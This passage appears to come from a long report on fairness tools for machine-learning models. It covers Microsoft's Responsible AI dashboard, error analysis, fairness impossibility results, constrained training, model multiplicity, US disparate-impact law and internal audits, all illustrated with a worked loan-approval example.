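The cohort's error rate is 44%, and its coverage is 25% because it contains 44 of the 176 errors. The developer needs both figures to decide where to start. A branch with 12 errors among 20 people would have a higher error rate, 60%, but would cover less than 7% of the errors.

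The gap between the groups is 8 percentage points overall but 1.6 points outside the cohort, mainly because recently self-employed people make up 25% of group B but only 6.25% of group A. If they made up 6.25% of both groups and the error rates within each row stayed the same, B's overall error rate would be 18% and the gap would be 2 points. About 6 of the 8 points therefore come from group B having more of these applicants, whom the model handles badly in both groups. The remaining difference inside the cohort, 24 errors against 20, could easily be chance.

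A fairness table alone would have shown error rates of 16% for group A and 24% for group B. The developer might have responded with a correction for everyone in group B, including 150 people for whom the model is almost as accurate as it is for group A.

An attribution chart could have failed to reveal the cohort too, because it ranks inputs by their average effect on the score across all applicants. Suppose the model is linear and recent self-employment lowers a score by 10 points. SHAP measures effects relative to the average applicant, so it gives this input −9 points for each of the 100 self-employed people and +1 for each of the other 900. Ignoring sign, the input's average effect is only 1.8 points. If missed payments average 5 points, they will rank higher on the chart, even though the model makes a quarter of its errors on the recently self-employed.

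Microsoft's demonstrations contain similar contrasts. In *Responsible Machine Learning with Error Analysis* (Besmira Nushi, 2021), a model that predicted incomes from US census data was wrong for 23.65% of people overall, but for 96.77% of married people with more than 12 years of education and capital gains above 4,401. The model contained only three small decision trees, so a better one would probably have done less badly on this group. In Minsoo's demonstration, which used invented data about programmers, an attribution chart ranked the choice between tabs and spaces far above any other input, but the error tree showed the most errors among certain programmers in Antarctica.

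### Taking the cohort from one component to the next

When the developer selects a branch of the error tree, it becomes a temporary cohort in the other components. She can also save it under a name, or define a cohort herself by filtering on features, predictions, true outcomes or types of error, as Microsoft's *Use the Responsible AI dashboard in Azure Machine Learning studio* explains. For the recently self-employed applicants, she might work like this:

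1. In the fairness view, she splits the cohort by group and sees error rates of 40% and 48%.
2. In the data view, she notices that many of these applicants have very low incomes. The column holds last year's business income, which covers only three months for somebody who started in October.
3. In the explanation view, she finds that income affects scores in this cohort more than any other input, although missed payments matter more among applicants as a whole.
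4. In the counterfactual view, she finds that a higher income alone would reverse many of the refusals.

She now has a hypothesis, which she can test by converting part-year incomes to annual ones and running the model again. But she had to know what the income column meant to form it, and Kaur and colleagues' experiments suggest that many data scientists would have explained the low figures without suspecting a problem. She also can't carry the cohort over to the causal component, which estimates effects for the whole data set and for individual applicants, and recommends interventions for segments of the data.

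### What the error tree leaves unexplained

An error rate counts wrong refusals and wrong approvals together. Across the whole data set, the model wrongly refuses 24 repayers in group B and wrongly approves 24 defaulters, so B's 24 errors in the cohort could be all of one kind or a mixture. If they were all approved defaulters, the cohort would account for most of the gap in error rates but contain none of B's wrongly refused repayers. Fixing those errors would not change B's true positive rate. The developer can check by filtering the cohort for each type of error.

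A real bank would know the outcomes only of loans it had granted, so the tree could find some of the 88 applicants who were approved and defaulted, but none of the 88 who were refused and would have repaid. If the model wrongly refused almost everyone in a cohort, that cohort would barely appear in the data.

A small cohort can have a high error rate by chance. By default, a final branch must contain at least 20 cases, according to Microsoft's *Generate a Responsible AI insights with YAML and Python*. A random set of 20 applicants has about a 5% chance of containing seven or more errors, which would be twice the overall rate. The software compares many possible branches, so it is likely to find a few such sets. Chance can't plausibly explain 44 errors among 100 people, but the developer should check smaller cohorts on new applications before she changes the model.

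Error analysis also can't detect unfairness that doesn't involve errors, such as the gap in approval rates that would remain even with a perfect model. Someone who objects to that gap would need the fairness view to see it, and would need to justify preferring equal approval rates to accurate decisions.

### Limits of the dashboard

The Azure version accepts only tabular data and models in the format of scikit-learn, a popular Python library, though developers can wrap other models to fit. Microsoft provides separate open-source dashboards for text and images. The Azure version displays at most 5,000 cases, so a lender with more cases has to take a sample. If a fault affected 200 of 100,000 applicants, a random sample of 5,000 would include about ten of them, too few to get their own branch in the tree. Nushi's demonstration shows that the open-source tool can avoid this problem by analysing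 errors in the full data set and calculating explanations for a sample.

Mitigation requires other software. Fairlearn has algorithms that retrain a model under a fairness constraint or adjust its decisions after training. Microsoft's *Responsible AI* describes two more tools: a Mitigations Library for problems such as missing or poor data on a subgroup, and a Tracker that compares versions of a model cohort by cohort. The Tracker could show the bank that a change had helped self-employed applicants while harming others, a difference that might not be visible in the overall error rate.

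No component of the dashboard determines which demand should take priority. The bank might reduce errors in the cohort by collecting applicants' monthly bank statements, which would reduce their privacy, or by adding inputs that make the model harder to understand. The dashboard would show how error rates changed for each group, but it does not measure the loss of privacy. It can also show that a change improves one fairness measure and worsens another, but it has no rule for choosing between them.

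### The scorecard

The developer can export the results as a scorecard, a PDF report for people who will not use the dashboard. It summarises the data, the model's performance, the cohorts on which it performs best and worst, its most important inputs and the fairness results. Microsoft's *Share Responsible AI insights using the Responsible AI scorecard (preview)* suggests that managers give the data scientists target values for performance and fairness, then use the report to help decide whether to deploy the model. Auditors and risk officers can also use the report.

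The result depends on how the managers set those targets. The loan model is right for 84% of group A and 76% of group B. It fails if the target is a difference in accuracy of at most 5 percentage points, but passes if the target is a ratio of at least 0.9, because 76 ÷ 84 is 0.905. Microsoft warns in its instructions that this choice affects the scale of the target, but leaves the choice to the user. The fairness measures it lists for the scorecard include the true positive rate but not the false positive rate, so the bank could set a target for equal opportunity but not for equalised odds.

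Readers of the scorecard therefore need to know who chose the targets and whether they chose them before seeing the results. An auditor can question what is in the report, but the report does not require anyone at the bank to answer.

### Whether Microsoft still maintains it

Microsoft still supported the dashboard in 2026, but development of the free version had slowed. In May 2026, DepScope's *raiwidgets* page still listed a July 2024 release as the newest version of the package that contains the dashboard. SourcePulse's *responsible-ai-toolbox* page records a change to the underlying code about four weeks before its late-May listing, but rates the project's responsiveness as "Inactive". When Ecosyste.ms recorded the Mitigations Library's status in 2025, the library had not changed since December 2023.

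On Azure, the dashboard has had more support. According to a staff reply in *AutoML "View Explanations" No Longer Showing Charts in Azure Machine Learning Studio* (2025), Microsoft removed an older explanations tab in March 2025 and told users to move to the dashboard. A related Azure package had a new release in February 2026 (piwheels, *azureml-responsibleai*), and Microsoft was still documenting the dashboard a month later. But the scorecard was still a preview feature in December 2025, more than three years after its launch. Microsoft recommends against using it for production workloads (*Use Responsible AI scorecard (preview) in Azure Machine Learning*). A bank that builds its approval process around the scorecard would be relying on a feature with no service guarantee.

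### How other toolkits divide the work

IBM, Google, Amazon and a research group in Warsaw have combined these functions in other ways.

| Toolkit | What it combines | What the developer has to do elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's dashboard | Error cohorts, fairness measures, explanations, counterfactuals and causal estimates | Mitigation and comparison of model versions |
| IBM's AI Fairness 360 | Fairness measures and mitigation algorithms | Explanations, for which IBM made a separate package, AI Explainability 360 |
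| dalex, from Warsaw | Explanations, fairness checks and some mitigation, for models from many software libraries | An automatic search for cohorts with many errors |
| Google's What-If Tool and Learning Interpretability Tool (LIT) | Editing of individual cases, counterfactuals and comparison of subgroups; LIT adds explanations for text models | Mitigation |
| Amazon SageMaker Clarify | Bias measures before and after training, SHAP attributions, and monitoring of a model in use | Mitigation |

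AI Fairness 360 is better than Microsoft's dashboard at measuring and reducing bias. Deng, Nagireddy and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring How Machine Learning Practitioners (Try To) Use Fairness Toolkits*, count more than 71 bias measures and nine mitigation algorithms in it, so a developer can measure a gap and reduce it with one package. But she might not discover that most of the gap comes from one cohort, and might apply a general correction to a problem with one column of data. IBM recommends its toolkit only for allocation or risk assessment tasks with well-defined protected attributes.

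Clarify's monitoring can detect problems that a single check before launch cannot. Suppose half of next year's applicants in group B are recently self-employed, up from a quarter. If the error rates within each cohort stay at 48% and 16%, B's overall error rate will rise from 24% to 32% without any change to the model. A bank that monitors its model would see the gap grow, though it could count the errors only after borrowers had repaid or defaulted.

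### Tools for generative systems

Companies have built new tools to test the outputs of systems that generate text or images. Microsoft offers an Azure AI Evaluation software kit and a matching interface in Foundry, its platform for building AI applications. *Azure Responsible AI tools*, a list by the UK environment department Defra, includes a tool for testing whether users can bypass an application's safeguards or make it produce harmful content, and a monitor that shows what is triggering the content filters. Microsoft also has a newer toolkit for governing AI agents, which was under active development in May 2026 (beam, *Is microsoft/agent-governance-toolkit still actively maintained?*, 2026).

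Amazon extended Clarify to language models in 2023. One of its tests checks whether a model assigns a higher probability to a stereotyped sentence than to a version about a different group. Google's LIT has handled language models from the start, and SourcePulse lists it as updated in May 2026.

These tools replace only part of what the dashboard does. A bank that uses a language model to screen CVs could test every answer for offensive content and find none, even though the model invited Emily to interview more often than Greg. The bank can still use the older method by running the CVs again with the names swapped, then putting the model's yes-or-no decisions in a table with each candidate's experience, education and group. Fairlearn can calculate interview rates from this table. If the bank counted each decision that changed with the name as an error, an error tree could search for cohorts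 where such changes are common. Explaining the decisions is harder because the model read the full CV, while the table contains only the bank's summary of it.

### How practitioners use fairness toolkits

Deng and colleagues watched 11 practitioners use Fairlearn and AI Fairness 360 for the first time. All of them had encountered fairness problems at work. Their task was to predict how well students at Portuguese secondary schools would perform, so that teachers could decide who needed tutoring. The participants explored the data and trained a model in advance, then spent an hour with the researchers, thinking aloud as they tried out the toolkits.

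Nine of the 11 participants assumed that sex was a sensitive attribute, and seven of those nine tried to make their model fair by removing or ignoring sensitive attributes. None of the seven considered that other columns might reveal the same information. Most participants later copied code from the toolkits' examples, and only one tried to reason through the consequences of choosing a fairness measure or sensitive attribute.

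The software also influenced how people defined the problem. Of the seven participants who began by predicting a number, such as a grade, five switched to predicting a category when they saw that the toolkits supported this better. The change can alter who gets help. If the pass mark is 10, students with predicted grades of 3 and 9 both become "fail", and no one can tell from the prediction which of them needs tutoring more. Only two people in the study objected to letting the toolkit influence the problem.

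Participants liked visual displays. One felt uneasy about what Fairlearn was doing to the data until the researchers showed its dashboard, which the project no longer develops. Several thought charts would help them convince managers. That supports the idea behind Microsoft's scorecard, but the experiments with misleading explanations showed that people can feel reassured by a chart without understanding it.

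The study is small, and its participants were beginners working under time pressure. But a survey by the same researchers suggests that practitioners are often short of time too. Of 24 practitioners who answered the question, 14 said they would look for the fastest available solution to a fairness problem. Only five of 31 said their organisation had a defined process for dealing with one. The respondents were volunteers interested in the subject, so practitioners in general may have even less support. The toolkits have changed since 2022, but better software would not give people more time or a clearer idea of what fairness requires in their case.

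*Designing for Ethical AI* (Narayanan, 2025) found similar problems in eight products that build models automatically. The thesis tested them on hiring data and examined how well they would help a human-resources manager without technical training. Most relied on the user to notice bias, and very few displayed comparisons of fairness measures between groups. Those that reported fairness results usually gave the final figures without explaining the cause. The thesis simulated such a manager's steps, so it shows what the products offer but not how often real managers would miss a problem.

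### Whether the tools work

*The "Who", "What", and "How" of Responsible AI Governance* (Kuehnert, Kim and colleagues, 2025) is the largest recent review of responsible AI tools. It covers 226 tools, including software, checklists and procedures, and sorts them by who they are for and which stage of an AI project they address. Only 82 (36.3%) came with evidence that their creators had checked whether they were usable or effective. The review puts the number without such evidence at 151, but 226 minus 82 is 144, which matches the 63.7% it reports.

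Even 36.3% is generous, because the review accepted hypothetical case studies as validation, along with tests of the code and pilots in real organisations. Tests of the code can show that a fairness package calculates error rates correctly, and a hypothetical case study can show how a developer might use those rates. Neither shows whether the tool helps real developers find more faults in their models, or whether the people affected by those models get better decisions.

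The tools with some validation mostly serve technical staff:

| Who or what the tool addresses | Share of the 82 validated tools |
|---|---|
| Developers | 78.0% |
| Organisational leaders | 18.3% |
| People who use a model's output, such as loan officers | 11.0% |
| People the system affects, such as applicants | 9.8% |
| Building the model | 59.8% |
| Deciding whether AI is worth using at all | 17.1% |
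| Monitoring a model in use | 26.8% |

A tool can appear in several rows of the table. Kuehnert and colleagues excluded very narrow tools, such as those for a single explanation method. Most of these presumably serve developers too, so the imbalance may be larger than the table shows. Kuehnert and colleagues found only one validated tool, a procedure called Community Jury, that involved affected communities in deciding whether a system was worth building. Several of the tools for affected people help them discover harm only after a system is in use.

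Microsoft's dashboard fits this pattern. It can help a developer find the 100 self-employed applicants, but the refused applicants among them have no access to it, and the loan officer would see only what the developer chose to share. The bank could test fairly cheaply how much the dashboard helps developers by planting several faults in some copies of the loan model and giving half its developers the combined dashboard and half the separate packages. It could then compare how many faults each group found, how many sound models they wrongly rejected and how long they took.

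## Searching for models that meet several demands at once

The dashboard can show the bank that retraining has narrowed one gap and widened another. For some combinations of measures, no model can eliminate every gap, so a developer could train thousands of models without finding one that does.

### Rates that cannot all be equal

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that a simple identity links the rates in the bank's table. For any group,

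false positive rate = p/(1 − p) × (1 − precision)/precision × true positive rate,

where p is the share of the group who would repay. The formula comes from counting people. The true positive rate gives the number of approved repayers, and precision gives the number of approved defaulters for each of them. Dividing the approved defaulters by all the defaulters in the group gives the false positive rate.

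In the loan example, p/(1 − p) is 4 in group A, where 80% would repay, and 1.5 in group B, where 60% would. If the developer raised B's precision and true positive rate to 90%, the same as A's, the false positive rates would have to be 40% in A (4 × 1/9 × 0.9) and 15% in B (1.5 × 1/9 × 0.9). If the bank instead set the true positive rate at 90% and the false positive rate at 40% in both groups, as equalised odds allows, it would approve 108 repayers and 32 defaulters in B. B's precision would then be 77%, compared with 90% in A.

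Chouldechova used the identity to explain a dispute about COMPAS, a score that estimates a criminal defendant's risk of reoffending. The news organisation ProPublica had found that black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to be rated high risk. Northpointe, which developed COMPAS, replied that high-risk ratings were equally reliable for both groups. Both findings were correct. The recorded reoffending rate was 51% for black defendants and 39% for white defendants. If precision and the true positive rate were the same for both groups, that difference alone would make the false positive rate about 1.6 times as high for black defendants.

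The identity allows all three measures to match across groups if a model approves no defaulters. Its precision is then 100% and its false positive rate is zero in every group, and it could also approve the same share of repayers in each. A very cautious bank might come close to this by refusing many people who would repay.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a related theorem about scores, such as a 70% chance of repaying. They set three conditions:

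- Calibration within groups: of the people in either group with a score of 70%, 70% repay, and likewise for every other score.
- Balance for the positive class: repayers have the same average score in both groups.
- Balance for the negative class: defaulters have the same average score in both groups.

A score can meet all three only if it predicts perfectly or the groups have equal repayment rates. Let x be the average score of repayers and y the average score of defaulters. Calibration makes each group's average score equal to its repayment rate p, so px + (1 − p)y = p, and therefore y = p/(1 − p) × (1 − x). This gives y = 4(1 − x) for group A and y = 1.5(1 − x) for group B. Both equations hold only if x = 1 and y = 0, which is perfect prediction. If the groups had the same p, the two equations would be identical and there would be no conflict.

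Settling for near-equality does not help much. Kleinberg and colleagues also proved that a score can come close to meeting all three conditions only when predictions are nearly perfect or the groups' repayment rates are nearly equal. This is true whether a loan officer or a computer makes the estimates. They did not recommend which condition to give up, so the bank has to choose before it starts searching.

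### Training a model under a fairness cap

Once the bank has chosen a measure, it can build the measure into training. *A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification* (2018) introduced the best-known method, which the Fairlearn package implements. The method looks for the lowest error rate among models whose gap between groups stays below a cap. *A Generalised Exponentiated Gradient Approach to Enhance Fairness* (2026) describes it as a contest between a learner and an auditor, both of which are parts of the software:

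1. The learner trains an ordinary model on the bank's data.
2. The auditor measures the gaps and raises the penalty on the constraint that the model violates most. If the model refuses too many of B's repayers, each such refusal now counts for more than one error.
3. The learner trains again with the new penalties, and the two steps repeat until the gaps settle near the cap.

The software needs group labels to train a model, but the model can then decide applications without them. This makes the model easier to use lawfully than the "improved" rules in the simplicity theorems, which had to identify members of the disadvantaged group.

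*BiMi Sheets* (2025), a set of information sheets on bias-mitigation methods, warns that in one version of the method the gap between two groups can be up to twice the cap the user enters. This is because the method compares each group with the overall average. With a cap of 5 points, two groups of equal size could be 5 points on either side of the average, and so 10 points apart. In the bank's data the largest possible gap would be about 6 points, because most repayers belong to A, which keeps A's rate close to the average.

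### Comparing candidates on a Pareto frontier

Training with one cap produces only one model, so the bank can repeat the training with different caps and different kinds of model to see what else is possible. Suppose it ends up with four alternatives to its current model.

| Model | Error rate | Gap in true positive rates | Inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current model | 17.6% | 10 points | 36 |
| Candidate P | 18.7% | 6 points | 36 |
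| Candidate Q | 19.2% | 2 points | 36 |
| Scorecard R | 19.0% | 8 points | 8 |
| Candidate S | 19.5% | 9 points | 36 |

The bank can discard S, because P and Q both make fewer errors and have smaller gaps. P also makes fewer errors than the scorecard and has a smaller gap, but the scorecard is much easier to read. If readability counts, four models remain. They form the Pareto frontier, the set of models for which any alternative that is better on one measure is worse on another. Adding a measure can bring models back onto the frontier, as readability did with the scorecard, so a bank with many demands may be able to rule out very few models.

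A common shortcut is to give the gap a weight, w, and pick the model with the lowest value of error + w × gap. This selects the current model when w is below 0.2 and Q when w is above 0.2. No weight selects P, although P would suit a bank that wants a gap of at most 6 points and an error rate below 19%. On a graph of error against gap, P lies above the straight line from the current model to Q, and minimizing a weighted sum never selects a point above such a line. Capping the gap at 6 points does select P, because P has the lowest error rate of the models that meet the cap.

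The reductions method instead deals with dents by mixing models. If the bank tossed a coin for each application to choose between the current model and Q, its average error rate would be 18.4% and its gap 6 points, which is better than P. But two applicants with identical files could then get different decisions, and the bank would have to mention the coin to explain a refusal honestly. *FIFA* (2022) distinguishes this randomised version from a grid search, which returns a single model with fixed decisions. A bank that has to explain each refusal has a good reason to accept P's slightly higher error rate.

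The models' positions on such a frontier are also uncertain. B has only 120 repayers, so the 4-point difference between P's gap and Q's amounts to about five people.

### Many models with nearly the same accuracy

Developers often find that very different models make about the same number of errors. This is called model multiplicity, and *Selecting for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2025) distinguishes two forms of it. In procedural multiplicity, models reach equally accurate predictions in different ways, as a scorecard and a large collection of decision trees might. In predictive multiplicity, equally accurate models give different predictions for particular people. Two models that each make 176 errors among the bank's 1,000 applicants could give different predictions for as many as 352 of them, if the models were never wrong about the same applicant.

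The statistician Leo Breiman called this the Rashomon effect in 2001, after the film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of one event. Fazelpour (2024), in *Disciplining Deliberation*, gives a formal definition of the set of accurate models, which other researchers call the Rashomon set:

{h in H : L(h) ≤ L(h*) + t},

where H contains all the models under consideration, L is a measure of error, h* is the most accurate model and t is the extra error that the user will tolerate. If the bank's current model is the most accurate and t is 1.5 percentage points, the set contains every model with an error rate up to 19.1%. P and the scorecard belong to it and Q narrowly misses. A slightly larger t would admit Q, so somebody has to justify the tolerance as well as the fairness measure.

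If any model in this set meets a demand for fairness or readability, the bank can meet that demand without giving up more accuracy than it can tolerate. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (Vidal and Ferry, 2026) presents the effect as an opportunity, because the developer can choose among accurate models instead of looking only for the most accurate one. The effect is less welcome to a refused applicant. If another model in the set would have approved her, the bank cannot defend her refusal on accuracy alone.

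### How to search the set, and when to stop

The simplest search is to retrain a model hundreds of times with different random starting points, settings and subsets of inputs. The developer discards any model with too many errors and picks the one with the smallest fairness gap from the rest. This works for almost any kind of model, but it finds only models that the training process tends to produce. Constrained training is more direct, because the developer can set a maximum error rate and minimise the fairness gap within it.

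For small interpretable models, software can sometimes search all the possibilities. With 36 inputs, there are about 69 billion ways to include or leave out each one, too many to train one by one. Branch and bound eliminates them in bulk. Suppose a calculation shows that every scorecard without the missed-payments input must make at least 230 errors. The bank's limit is 191, so the software can discard half of the 69 billion combinations. Such a search can prove that no scorecard of a given size meets the bank's limits, whereas a thousand failed retrainings are only evidence of it. Vidal and Ferry report that solvers for one common class of these problems have become between a thousand and a million times faster since the early 2000s, partly through better hardware, but they still consider scale the main obstacle.

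Choosing the best of many models also tends to make the chosen model look fairer than it is. A true positive rate of 80% measured on B's 120 repayers has a standard error of nearly 4 points, so if 200 models all had a real gap of 10 points, one could appear to have a much smaller gap by chance. The bank should measure the chosen model's gap again on applicants whose data was not used to choose it.

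A lender that hasn't searched exhaustively could always train one more model in the hope of finding a fairer one. *Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2025) gives firms a way to show that they have searched enough. As a simplified example, suppose the bank picks its best model, trains 200 new ones in the same way, and finds none that is fairer and just as accurate. It can then be 95% confident that fewer than 1.5% of the models from that training process would be an improvement. A different process, such as one that uses correct data on foreign credit histories, might still produce a better model.

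### Less discriminatory alternatives in US law

US discrimination law gave lenders and employers a reason to carry out such searches. Courts generally apply a three-step test to disparate impact claims, and *Audits Under Resource, Data, and Access Constraints* (2025) sets out the test for employment. First, the plaintiff shows that a neutral-looking practice harms a protected group more than others. The defendant can then answer that the practice serves an important and legitimate business purpose. The plaintiff can still win by proving that a less discriminatory alternative would have served the same purpose without undue hardship. Model multiplicity makes it more likely that such an alternative exists. *Bridging Research Gaps Between Academic Research and Legal Investigations of Algorithmic Discrimination* (2025) discusses a 2022 case against the insurer State Farm, in which the plaintiffs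 asked in their complaint whether equally valid ways of processing claims would have had less discriminatory effects.

Regulators never settled how much accuracy a lender must give up. According to *Algorithmic UDAP* (2025), the US housing department rejected the view that an alternative must be "equally effective" and required only that it be supported by evidence and not be speculative. *Algorithmic UDAP* also considers a fixed exchange rate, such as two points less disparity for each point of accuracy lost. If that rate were applied to the bank's gap in true positive rates, P would qualify because it removes 4 points of the gap for 1.1 points of extra error, but the scorecard would not because it removes only 2 points for 1.4. If the law required equal accuracy, none of P, Q and the scorecard would qualify.

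In consumer lending, these questions lost their federal legal force in 2026, when the CFPB removed the effects test. Its rule now states that the credit statute "does not provide that the 'effects test' applies", according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *Advocacy groups and private companies file lawsuit against revised ECOA rule* (2026). National Mortgage News' *CFPB sued over new rule that would weaken fair-lending laws* concludes that banks will no longer have a legal duty to test their algorithms for accidental bias. BLDS and SolasAI, two firms that help lenders run these tests, joined the first lawsuit against the rule because they expect to lose business.

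A lender that stopped searching would still be taking a risk. In *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig considers it unclear whether courts will accept the bureau's interpretation. State law may also apply. The compliance site RiskTemplate (2026) lists California, Massachusetts, New Jersey and New York as states that still recognise disparate impact.

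### How much accuracy fairness costs in practice

In *Empirical observation of negligible fairness-accuracy trade-offs in machine learning for public policy* (2020), Rodolfa and colleagues studied real policy problems in education, mental health, criminal justice and housing safety, where an agency could help only a limited number of people. By adjusting the selection after training, they made the models substantially fairer with a negligible loss of accuracy.

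The result is plausible because people just above and just below a cut-off have similar scores. Suppose an agency replaces the last five people it selected from one group, each with a 51% chance of needing help, with the next five from another group, each with a 49% chance. On average, this swap means 0.1 fewer correct selections. But it may be unlawful for a lender to choose people by group, in which case it would have to find a fairer model that ignores group membership.

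Results were less favourable in *FAIRPLAI* (Sanchez, Lopez and colleagues, 2025), where Fairlearn's constraints lowered accuracy by up to 6 percentage points across five data sets. The paper calls this loss insubstantial, but for the bank a 6-point drop would mean 60 more wrong decisions per 1,000 applicants.

Part of the disagreement may come from the choice of measure. A perfect model would approve 80% of group A and 60% of group B. To equalise those approval rates with the fewest mistakes, the bank would have to approve 40 of B's defaulters, which would lower accuracy by 4 percentage points. Equalising true positive rates would not lower accuracy, because they are already equal in a perfect model. Rodolfa's team compared true positive rates, the share of people in need that each model found in each group, while Sanchez and colleagues tested equal approval rates and equalised odds. Anyone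 who claims that fairness greatly or barely reduces accuracy therefore has to specify the measure, the groups' underlying rates and the starting model.

### Whether a conflict between metrics is a conflict between values

Suppose the bank has searched thoroughly and every model with a smaller gap makes more errors. Fazelpour gives three reasons to doubt the common conclusion that the bank must then choose between fairness and accuracy.

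The measured outcome may be a poor substitute for the one that matters. In a well-known American case, a health model used spending on patients as a measure of their medical need, which underestimated the needs of black patients. The bank could have a similar problem. If 10 of the 24 approved borrowers in group B listed as defaulters had in fact repaid, but the bank failed to record their payments, B's true precision would be 88%, not 80%. Because of these errors, a model that approved more people like them would look less fair and less accurate than it really was.

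A model is also often only one part of a decision. Suppose one model is right for 84% of applicants, but the loan officer never catches its mistakes. A readable model is right for only 82%, but she catches a third of its mistakes and never overrules it when it is right. The bank would decide correctly for 88% of applicants with the readable model and 84% with the other. Earlier experiments showed that a readable model can make people worse at catching errors, so the bank would have to test this with its own officers.

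Finally, a model's effects can change over time. If the bank closes a gap by lending to people who cannot repay, their defaults damage their credit records and may widen the gap in later years. A model update can raise overall accuracy and still lead to worse decisions if it introduces errors in cases where staff had learned to trust the model.

These arguments show that measured trade-offs can overstate or understate the conflict between values, but not how often this happens. Fazelpour accepts that some conflicts are real and that a wider view can uncover new ones. The practical advice is to check the data and definitions behind a trade-off frontier before giving anything up.

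Datta and colleagues go further in *Tensions Between the Proxies of Human Values in AI*. They call the reliance on mathematical definitions of privacy, fairness and transparency fundamentally misguided, because each definition is an imperfect stand-in that researchers developed separately. For example, a bank could meet a strict differential privacy budget in training and still guess every applicant's ethnicity from their surname, which many applicants would consider an invasion of privacy. Datta and colleagues want definitions suited to each setting, which they expect to conflict less. But this would make accountability harder, since a regulator could no longer easily compare two banks that defined fairness differently.

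### The proposal to use causal models

Binkyte, Sheth and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, trace the trade-offs to a common cause. Each demand requires the model's behaviour to stay the same when something changes, a property they call invariance. For fairness, the change is in a person's group; for privacy, in whether the training data includes one person's record; and for robustness, in the setting, such as a different hospital. An explainable model should respond to relevant changes and ignore irrelevant ones. A model trained for accuracy alone uses any correlation that helps, including those that violate these demands.

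Their remedy is a causal graph, a diagram of which factors influence which. In the bank's case, one path might run from group B through a misrecorded foreign credit history to a refusal. Another might run from group B through lower income to real difficulty repaying. A purely statistical constraint weakens both paths because both are correlated with the group. With a graph, the developer can block the first path and keep the second.

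Binkyte and colleagues demonstrated this on invented data about patients who return to hospital within 30 days. Age affected the outcome legitimately through laboratory results and unfairly through type of insurance. A model trained to ignore age in all its forms lost much of its accuracy because it also ignored some of the information in the laboratory results. Adding privacy noise to every input also reduced accuracy, and an attacker could still infer a patient's insurance from the other data. The model built with the graph did best on fairness, privacy and explainability.

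That success is weak evidence for the method. The researchers wrote the equations that generated the data and gave the winning model the correct graph. They also measured explainability as the share of a prediction's variation that came from causally justified inputs, so a model restricted to those inputs was bound to do well. They describe the simulation as a single example chosen as a clear illustration. In a real bank nobody has the correct graph, and the developer cannot always recover it from the data because, as Hardt and colleagues showed, different causal stories can produce identical statistics.

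Even with the graph, someone must decide whether the bank may count low income against an applicant when past discrimination helped to cause it. Binkyte and colleagues acknowledge that causal models cannot settle such moral disagreements. Chouldechova's identity also still applies, because it holds for any yes-or-no decision, however the bank reaches it.

### Choosing from the frontier with FAIRPLAI

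FAIRPLAI lets people choose among models and tries to make the options understandable. The software trains many models with different privacy budgets and fairness constraints, then measures each model's accuracy, privacy and gaps between groups. Users state their requirements in ordinary language, and the software converts them into settings. A "strict" fairness requirement means a gap of at most 3 percentage points, "moderate" means 5 and "lenient" means 10. "Strong" privacy means an ε between 0.5 and 1. Users also choose the fairness measure, the sensitive attributes to check, the minimum accuracy and which requirement takes priority.

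The system removes the models that do not meet the fairness and privacy limits and ranks the rest by accuracy. It describes the candidates in plain sentences, stating for example that approval rates will differ by no more than five percentage points. It then records the requirements, the available models, the final choice and the reasons for it in a "selection contract", so an auditor could later see which options the bank turned down.

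The paper's accuracy figures are hard to reconcile. One experiment compared ordinary models with models trained for both fairness and privacy. Another gave the system fairness and accuracy targets, with ε fixed at 1, and reported the accuracy of the models the system selected.

| Data | Ordinary model | Fairness and privacy together | Model selected to meet targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| US census incomes | 80% | 51% | 82% |
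| Portuguese students | 89% | 57% | 77% |
| HIV drug trial | 82% | 61% | 72% |
| Diabetes survey | 72% | 66% | 76% |
| COMPAS | 76% | 69% | 76% |

The 51% accuracy for census incomes is worse than a program could achieve by predicting that everyone earns less than $50,000, which is true of about three-quarters of the people in that data set. Yet the selected model, which also had to be fair and private, did better than the ordinary one. Sanchez and colleagues do not explain the difference, so readers cannot tell from the table how much the combined demands reduce accuracy. The selected models met both targets on three of the five data sets. On the student data the gap was 6 points against a target of 5, and on the diabetes data the model missed both targets.

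The system translated 86% of test requests into settings with every element correct. The researchers had written those requests in the system's controlled vocabulary, and a loan manager's wording would probably be harder to convert. Some mistakes confused equal opportunity with equalised odds. A bank that asked for one and received the other could get a different model, and its selection contract would record a requirement that nobody intended.

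## How organisations decide and record trade-offs

The search for a better loan model left four on the Pareto frontier: the current model, model P, model Q and the eight-input scorecard. Someone at the bank has to pick one, and a refused applicant, an auditor or a court may later ask who picked it and why.

*Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (Raji, Smart and colleagues, 2020) sets out a procedure for this kind of decision, called an internal audit. Before launch, employees from outside the product team examine the system, using training data and unfinished models that people outside the organisation rarely see. They review the system's purpose and possible harms (scoping), identify who is building it and how (mapping), collect the documents (artifact collection), test the system, and compare the results with the organisation's declared principles (reflection).

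The paper illustrates the procedure with two invented projects. A photo booth that detects smiles goes ahead after changes, while a tool for screening reports of child abuse may be delayed or cancelled. These examples are not evidence that real audits improve decisions.

### Impact assessment and thresholds

Microsoft (2022) set more detailed rules for its own product teams in the Responsible AI Standard. It required an impact assessment for every AI system, covering the system's purpose and how it might affect people. Teams needed reviewers' approval before starting development. They had to update the assessment at least once a year, and before adding a new use or moving to a new release stage.

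An early assessment can settle some conflicts by leading to a change in the design. For example, monthly bank statements would help the bank judge the 100 recently self-employed applicants. If the bank asks only those applicants for statements, the other 900 lose no privacy. An assessment can also lead to a project being stopped. It can record that a gap between groups A and B is likely, but it cannot settle how large a gap is acceptable.

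Raji and colleagues left open how close to parity a model has to be. They noted that safety engineers usually define a level of risk they will tolerate, and hoped that organisations could develop similar standards for ethics. Under its quality of service goal, Microsoft required teams to document any minimum performance level for all groups and the largest acceptable difference in performance between groups.

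The bank needs both a limit on the difference between the groups' true positive rates and a minimum rate for each group. With only the limit, it could close the 10-point gap by refusing 64 more applicants in group A who would have repaid. Both groups would then be at 80%, and nobody in group B would be better off. A minimum of 85% for each group would prevent this.

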